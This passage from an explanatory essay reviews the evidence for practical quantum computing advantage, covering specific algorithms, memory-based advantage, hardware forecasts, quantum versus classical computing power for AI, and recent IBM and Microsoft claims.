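Nothing had reached Stage V. Babbush and colleagues describe Stage III as a major unsolved problem outside code-breaking and the simulation of quantum systems, because commercial problems rarely meet the strict conditions the algorithms require. They recommend starting from an algorithm with a known advantage and looking for problems that fit it. The compendium, which covers Stages I and II, is meant to help with that search. Seven of its 13 Stage II entries are number-theory problems such as factoring.

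Three other Stage II entries concern planted inference, which means detecting a weak pattern hidden in noisy data. In one version there are n hidden bits, and each observation reports whether an odd or even number of some k of them are 1. Some reports are wrong, and the task is to tell such data from pure noise. The standard classical method takes about n^ℓ steps, where ℓ has to rise as the signal weakens. The quantum method takes about n^(ℓ/4) steps, multiplied by a fixed power of n, so the speedup approaches quartic when ℓ is large. A generalisation of Grover's algorithm reduces ℓ to ℓ/2 in the exponent, and building the starting state from the data, so that it already partly matches the hidden pattern, reduces it again to ℓ/4.

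The signal has to be strong enough to detect but too weak for fast classical methods. Even then, better classical algorithms can shrink the quantum advantage. A recent one reduced the speedup from quartic to quadratic for large k, which is below the compendium's threshold, though the speedup remains quartic for small k.

Optimal polynomial intersection is a curve-fitting problem in arithmetic modulo a prime number. Each of m points has a set of allowed values, and the aim is to find a polynomial with n coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The quantum algorithm uses interference to turn this into the problem of correcting errors in a coded message, for which fast methods exist. If half of all values are allowed at each point and there are ten points per coefficient, the best known fast classical method fits n points exactly and gets half of the rest by chance,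 55% in total. The quantum algorithm reaches about 72% in the same case.

Every known classical method would need exponential time to match that, though nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. A classically intractable instance would take an estimated 5.72 million Toffoli gates, which the 2023 article's machine could perform one at a time in about a minute. The speedup disappears if the problem lacks this algebraic structure. The suggested applications are in coding theory and cryptography, and the compendium does not present them as established uses.

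k-SAT, which generalises 3-SAT to k variables per condition, is a test case for the threshold. On hard random problems with k = 8, the best classical heuristic takes about 1.25^n steps and the quantum one about 1.11^n. This speedup is a power of about 2.1, barely more than quadratic, yet one analysis estimates that the crossover would come at about 15 hours, on problems with 179 variables and a machine with 74 million physical qubits. It would come later if more classical processors shared the search.

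The compendium places ground-state energy only in Stage I. Kammerlander and colleagues explain that researchers have mostly studied individual molecules and have not defined families of molecules that are typically hard for classical computers and easy for quantum ones. Without such a family, researchers cannot draw new examples to test whether a classical method tuned to one molecule works on others. The compendium labels only the particular result in each entry, and it says more advanced results may exist for the same problem. It also notes that people often cite ground-state energy as a Stage III or IV problem, and it still calls quantum simulation a leading application, perhaps the leading one. Even so, the field that Troyer recommended most strongly in 2023 has weaker evidence of typical hardness than some abstract problems with no known practical use.

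### An advantage in memory

In April 2026, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, again including Babbush, published the strongest challenge to the small-data rule, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. They accept the case against QRAM, and their method avoids storing the data at all.

Their method, quantum oracle sketching, builds an approximate oracle from a stream of random samples. Suppose the data consist of N items, each with a value f(x) of 0 or 1. When a sample (x, f(x)) arrives with value 1, the computer rotates the part of its quantum state that corresponds to x by a small angle. It discards each sample after processing it. Among M samples, each item appears about M/N times. The angle is πN/M, so the rotations for an item with value 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign of its weight, as a quantum algorithm requires of an oracle. The error shrinks in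 proportion to N/M, and an algorithm that makes Q oracle calls with total error ε needs about NQ²/ε samples.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log N can solve certain linear systems in this way from roughly N samples. They proved similar results for sorting items into two classes and for reducing data to their main direction of variation. A classical computer with memory below about N^0.99 cannot do the same with that number of samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays fixed, such a classical computer needs superpolynomially more samples.

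The classical limit comes from a counting argument. In the hard cases, each useful piece of information is spread over a block of N noisy samples, so a machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. After M samples, it has gathered at most about S·M/N useful bits. If the task requires more, the machine needs more memory or more data. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions about computational difficulty. Because it uses specially constructed cases, it shows that no small classical machine can handle every dataset that meets the conditions, but it doesn't show whether a particular real dataset is hard.

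The team ran classical simulations based on real data from film reviews and on gene activity in blood cells. They estimated that a quantum computer would need fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the classical streaming methods they tested needed about 10,000 times as much memory to perform as well. They predicted the quantum results from theory instead of simulating the full circuits, and compared them with general-purpose classical methods, not ones tuned to each dataset.

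None of this makes the quantum computer faster than a classical one with enough memory. The quantum computer still has to take in roughly N samples, one after another. Zhao and colleagues say that a classical computer with memory proportional to N would take about as long, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. On the 2023 article's machine, a billion samples would take at least three and a half hours, since picking out one item in a billion takes about 30 Toffoli gates and the machine performs 2.3 million a second. An ordinary computer can hold a billion items in memory and go through them in seconds.

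The compendium leaves out advantages of this kind because it covers only running time. They could matter when data arrive too fast to store, as in particle colliders and sky surveys, if the quantum computer can keep up with the stream. The small-data rule still holds for data that fit in classical memory.

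## What does the argument imply for forecasts of computing power?

Troyer had already applied the small-data rule to machine learning in an interview published in 2015, *Matthias Troyer on Quantum Computers*. He told Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, that even a quantum algorithm has to read its data first, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Many machine learning problems already have efficient classical methods, which leaves little room for improvement. Troyer expected quantum machine learning to help mainly with data from quantum experiments.

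### The 2015 forecast

Muehlhauser also asked how likely it was that an uncontroversial 500-qubit quantum computer would exist within 20 years. Troyer was "very confident" that one would. Engineers first had to build one long-lived logical qubit from hundreds or thousands of physical ones, which he considered the hardest step. He expected this within five to ten years, by 2025 at the latest, and expected them to couple two logical qubits on the same timescale. He thought scaling up to 500 would then take less than ten years, because it was a big engineering challenge with no fundamental obstacle.

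Whether the first step happened on time depends on how reliable the qubit has to be. In 2024 Google built a logical qubit that became more reliable as the team added physical qubits. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since done the same with neutral atoms held in place with lasers. Google's logical qubit failed about once every thousand rounds of error correction, as Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, noted in a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*.

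Useful calculations need far better qubits. Beverland, Murali and colleagues (2022), including Troyer and Hoefler, estimated in *Assessing requirements to scale to practical quantum advantage* that even a small simulation of a magnet allows each logical qubit only about one failure in 100 billion steps. Gidney gave a chance of over 90% that at least one group would reach about one failure per trillion logical operations before 2030. Companies are also still working out what to count as a scalable logical qubit. Ivezic (2026), in *Scalable Logical Qubits*, discusses four conditions set by Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab.

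The second step also came in time, at least on a lenient reading. The team from Harvard and QuEra computed with 48 logical qubits in 2023, although mostly with codes that detect errors without correcting them. For the third step, Hangleiter (2026) writes in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that companies are now building machines with about 100 logical qubits that could perform up to a million operations. Reaching 500 by 2035 would take a fivefold increase in about nine years, so Troyer's forecast looks plausible. But even 500 logical qubits may be too few for industrial chemistry. Beverland and colleagues estimated that one catalyst calculation needs 2,740, and the 2023 article assumed 10,000.

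### What a total of computing power counts

Forecasts of computing power usually multiply the number of operations a chip performs per second by the number of chips, and some also divide by price or energy use. The total is informative because classical operations are largely interchangeable, so a chip that is twice as fast takes about half as long on almost any program that suits it.

The 2023 article's figures imply that quantum computers would add almost nothing to total computing power, though the article is not about such forecasts. An A100 GPU performs about 20 billion times as many 16-bit operations per second as the future quantum computer the article describes. A million of those quantum computers would together perform about 10.5 billion operations per second, less than a ten-thousandth of what one A100 does.

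Quantum computers would also need classical computing power. Error correction produces a stream of measurements that a classical computer has to interpret while the calculation runs. For a machine with a few million physical qubits, Beverland and colleagues estimated that this takes petascale computing, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the 16-bit output of five A100s.

The comparison by price is similar. In *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023) calculated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations on a rented Amazon server, but only about 10⁸ gates on IBM's 127-qubit machine. They assumed that error correction would multiply the number of gates needed by 100, which widens the gap to a factor of 10⁸. Their server had a 32-core processor that performs 152 billion operations a second. The A100, a chip used for AI, performs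 more than a thousand times as many, though at lower precision, so the gap between quantum computers and AI chips is probably wider still.

A forecast of computing power makes more sense if it gives quantum computers a separate term for each problem they can speed up, with the date, size and price at which a quantum computer first becomes the better choice. A single multiplier on the classical total would not work, because it would be far below one for ordinary arithmetic and astronomically large for factoring. Quantum computing also should not be treated as the successor to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Better transistors sped up most existing software, while a quantum computer speeds up only the problems for which somebody has found a suitable quantum algorithm.

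### AI training and inference

AI is the largest use of new computing power, and it consists mostly of arithmetic on large amounts of data. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it multiplies its input by its weights, which are numbers set in training. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each one. At the rates in the 2023 article, these would take an A100 about half a millisecond and the quantum computer about 110 days. Reading the weights alone, at 16 bits each, would take the quantum computer 27 minutes.

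Training repeats this kind of arithmetic over trillions of tokens. A quantum algorithm could help only if it needed far fewer steps and avoided reading most of the data, and no known algorithm does both for training a large model. The memory advantage that Zhao and colleagues proved does not change this, because their method must still read the samples one by one. Forecasts of AI training and inference capacity can therefore reasonably leave out quantum computers, unless somebody discovers a very different algorithm.

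After the Q2B conference in late 2025, Aaronson repeated that any benefits for machine learning and optimisation would be modest and probably slow to matter in practice. He also sees almost no overlap at present between the companies trying to solve the technical problems and those selling investors and governments a story about revolutionising optimisation, machine learning and finance.

### Materials and encryption

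Troyer's hopes for combining quantum computing with AI are about materials. He told Physics Today in October 2025 that AI models can screen candidate materials much faster than simulations can, but that they are never better than their training data, and classical simulations are approximate. Quantum computers could supply more accurate data for refining the models. He put the big impact "perhaps five years out", or around 2030. This application fits both his 2015 answer and the small-data rule, because simulating materials on a quantum computer needs little input.

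A quantum computer may supply too few examples for this plan. At the 4.8 days that Koh and colleagues estimated for one ruthenium catalyst, a single machine would produce about 76 data points a year. Simpler molecules would take less time, but classical methods also handle those better. The plan therefore needs either much faster quantum computers or AI models that can learn a lot from a few very accurate examples. If it works, some of the new materials could eventually lead to better classical chips, which would raise computing power indirectly. That would come years after the first useful calculation, because manufacturers would still have to test and adopt the materials.

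Code-breaking would not add to the supply of computing power either, but it would matter to everyone who relies on encryption. Aaronson warned that researchers who estimate how many qubits it takes to break deployed encryption will at some point stop publishing, and may have stopped already. He compared them to the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who sent their 1940 estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb to the military instead of a journal. Forecasters should therefore be careful with published qubit estimates, since the best private ones may be lower.

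### Forecasting one problem at a time

Choi and colleagues turned the comparison into a forecasting method. They define a "quantum economic advantage" as solving a problem faster than a classical computer of comparable cost. Two conditions have to hold:

- The quantum computer has enough logical qubits for a problem of size n.
- The problem is large enough for the better algorithm to outweigh the slower hardware.

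If the classical algorithm takes f(n) steps and the quantum one g(n), the smallest problem size n* at which the quantum computer catches up satisfies f(n*) = C · g(n*), where C is the number of classical operations that fit into the time of one quantum operation. They set C at a million. As quantum hardware improves, n* falls and the largest problem the hardware can handle grows. The advantage begins in the year when these two sizes are equal.

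For searching a list, f(n) = n and g(n) = √n, so n* = C², or a trillion items. Choi and colleagues used the example of searching for a sequence in a library of genomes. The search needs about 40 logical qubits, which they took to mean 40,000 physical ones. Extrapolating from IBM's roadmap, they expected IBM to have that many in 2026 or 2027, which was much too early. A later article on their method, Krass's *Is Quantum Computing Worth the Wait?*, starts from about 300 physical qubits for IBM and projects 14,600 by 2032. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the data-loading problem also applies to their example, though they suggest that repeated searches of the same data could still benefit.

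Choi and colleagues' assumptions are also much more favorable to quadratic speedups than those of the 2023 article. Under their assumptions, searching a trillion items takes about three minutes on either computer, whereas on the article's machines the crossover comes at 158 years for an oracle of 1,000 multiplications. The main reason is that Choi and colleagues compare the quantum computer with a single classical processor and count each check of an item as one operation.

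In *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this by adding parallel classical processors (100 million in their examples). Using the companies' own roadmaps, they calculated when each company's machines would first have an advantage at any problem size, and when those machines could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

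| | IBM | IonQ | QuEra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advantage in search | 2030 | 2030 | 2025 |
| First advantage in factoring | 2032 | 2029 | 2026 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 2034 | 2033 | 2028 |

Mejia and colleagues think the roadmaps, particularly QuEra's, are too optimistic, and the record so far supports their view. In July 2026 Menssen and colleagues, some of whom work at QuEra, wrote that programmable quantum computers had shown an advantage only on tasks designed to demonstrate one.

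A more basic problem with the search dates is that the method sets no limit on running time. IonQ's trapped-ion machines are slow, so with the calculator's settings for 2030 they overtake the classical processors only at about 10³² items, a search that would take either computer more than ten million years. The 2023 article's time limit avoids this, and a forecast for any particular problem needs a similar limit.

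The dates forecast for factoring are more reliable, because no classical computer can compete once a quantum computer has enough logical qubits to factor a 2,048-bit number. The date therefore depends mainly on the number of qubits and hardly on their speed. Forecasts still differ by several years. Mejia and colleagues cite Google researchers who mentioned the mid-2030s, and a 2020 forecast by Jaime Sevilla and a co-author that found RSA-2048 unlikely to be broken before 2039. Sevilla later helped found Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used for AI, so at least one forecaster of computing power has treated quantum computing as a separate question.

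### How far is the hardware from the article's machine?

The machines that Hangleiter says are being built would have about a hundredth as many logical qubits as the one assumed in the 2023 article. They would perform a million operations, fewer than that machine would perform in half a second.

The best comparison of speed across hardware types still comes from a model. Beverland and colleagues estimated the resources needed for three tasks on fast qubits, typical of superconducting circuits, and on slow ones, typical of trapped ions. The figures below assume one error in 10,000 physical operations.

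| Task | Logical qubits | Fast qubits (50-nanosecond gates) | Slow qubits (100-microsecond gates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a magnet of 100 spins | 230 | 110,000 physical qubits, 7 seconds | 110,000 physical qubits, 2.8 hours |
| Energy of a ruthenium catalyst | 2,740 | 1.9 million, 1 month | 1.6 million, 130 years |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | 25,481 | 8.7 million, 18 hours | 8.6 million, 3 years |

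In the factoring example, a logical step takes 5 microseconds on the fast qubits and 7 milliseconds on the slow ones. Superconducting machines could therefore meet the article's assumption of 10 microseconds, while trapped ions would be 700 times too slow. Neutral atoms are harder to place. Mejia and colleagues list a gate time of 250 nanoseconds for QuEra, but that excludes the time needed to move and read the atoms. Beverland and colleagues grouped proposals for large neutral-atom machines with trapped ions as several orders of magnitude too slow.

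Estimates have fallen a long way since 2022. Koh and colleagues estimate 4.8 days for a ruthenium catalyst on trapped ions, compared with 130 years in the table, although the two groups may not have modelled the same molecule in the same detail. Hangleiter reports that breaking encryption now seems to need only a few thousand logical qubits and billions of operations. Some of the drop from Beverland and colleagues' 25,481 logical qubits may come from counting differently, since they included the space for connecting logical qubits.

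The next machines will probably still be too small for such tasks. *Quantum Advantage in Resource Estimation* (2025) says it is unclear whether quantum computers capable of a million operations will have any advantage. It suggests using them to calculate the errors in quantum simulation algorithms, which would make resource estimates for larger machines more accurate and possibly lower.

Menssen and colleagues report that the number of physical qubits in neutral-atom computers has grown about 1.8-fold a year, while gate errors have fallen by about 40% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in qubits takes about eight years. They estimate that useful machines need between 100,000 and a million physical qubits and could arrive within a decade if the trends continue. However, the largest arrays do not usually have the most accurate gates, so the two trends still come from different machines.

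### IBM's claims of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 IBM announced that three papers, written with outside groups, had demonstrated quantum advantage. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes in most detail a way to check answers that no classical computer can reproduce. In earlier experiments, a quantum computer ran a random sequence of gates and returned strings of bits. Researchers could not calculate the correct probabilities for the hardest sequences, so they inferred the quality of the output from smaller or simpler cases.

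The team from IBM and the University of Chicago began with a Clifford circuit, a sequence of gates that classical computers can simulate efficiently, and checked its output. They then inserted T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, and kept the same built-in error checks. From the results of both, they calculated a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy of the hard computation. They used 70 logical qubits and cut the effective error per gate about tenfold.

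They did this by keeping only the runs that passed the checks, which becomes impractical in long computations. If 1% of the remaining runs failed at each step, only about 4 in 100,000 would survive 1,000 steps. So IBM's 70 logical qubits are not the error-corrected kind that the 2023 article assumes.

Producing these strings of bits has no known practical use, although Live Science called the three results "useful computations" in the summary of Greene's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (2026). The task fails one of Menssen and colleagues' conditions for practical quantum advantage, that it matter to people other than the builders of the hardware. A second paper, from Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit, comes closer, because it reports quantum phenomena that leading classical simulations cannot reproduce. Better classical methods could still simulate them, and IBM points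 to a public tracker that compares such claims with the best classical methods.

Classical methods sometimes outperform quantum machines. Hernández's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, published in Physics World in August 2026, reports that classical methods were more accurate than a quantum annealer on some models of disordered magnets. Specialists also disagree about whether quantum advantage has been shown at all. Hangleiter argues that random-circuit experiments have already shown it, on a nearly useless task, but fewer than half of the researchers he informally polled agreed.

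### Microsoft's timetable

Microsoft has the most ambitious plan relative to what it has shown. With the Majorana 2 chip, it moved its target for a useful machine from 2033 to 2029, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft rolls our Majorana 2 and bets new materials accelerate quantum computing*. That is slightly earlier than Troyer's October 2025 estimate of "perhaps five years". Microsoft is developing topological qubits, which should make fewer errors because they store information in pairs of states at the ends of tiny wires. Chetan Nayak, who leads its quantum hardware work, reports an average qubit lifetime of 20 seconds in *The Majorana 2 quantum processor*, compared with 1–12 milliseconds on the previous chip.

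The results come from an array of four qubits, whereas Beverland and colleagues estimated that the catalyst calculation would need 1.3 million of the best topological qubits they considered. They assumed that each operation would take 100 nanoseconds, which gave a running time of 12 days. Nayak describes operations "on the microsecond scale", and at one microsecond each, the calculation would take about four months. Error correction also depends on how often operations fail, which a long lifetime doesn't show.

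In June 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at St Andrews, of Microsoft's 2025 paper. Legg alleges coding errors and a flawed procedure for tuning the devices, and says that data Microsoft left out seem to contradict its claim, according to the University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft's quantum computing claims* (2026). Microsoft told Scientific American that *Nature* had also accepted and published its "thorough rebuttal". The critique does not cover the new chip's measurements, but Legg argues that the 2029 date is not credible without the underlying physics.

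DARPA's tests could provide better evidence than this exchange because the agency can examine the qubits itself. Microsoft is supplying them at its own research centre in Maryland.
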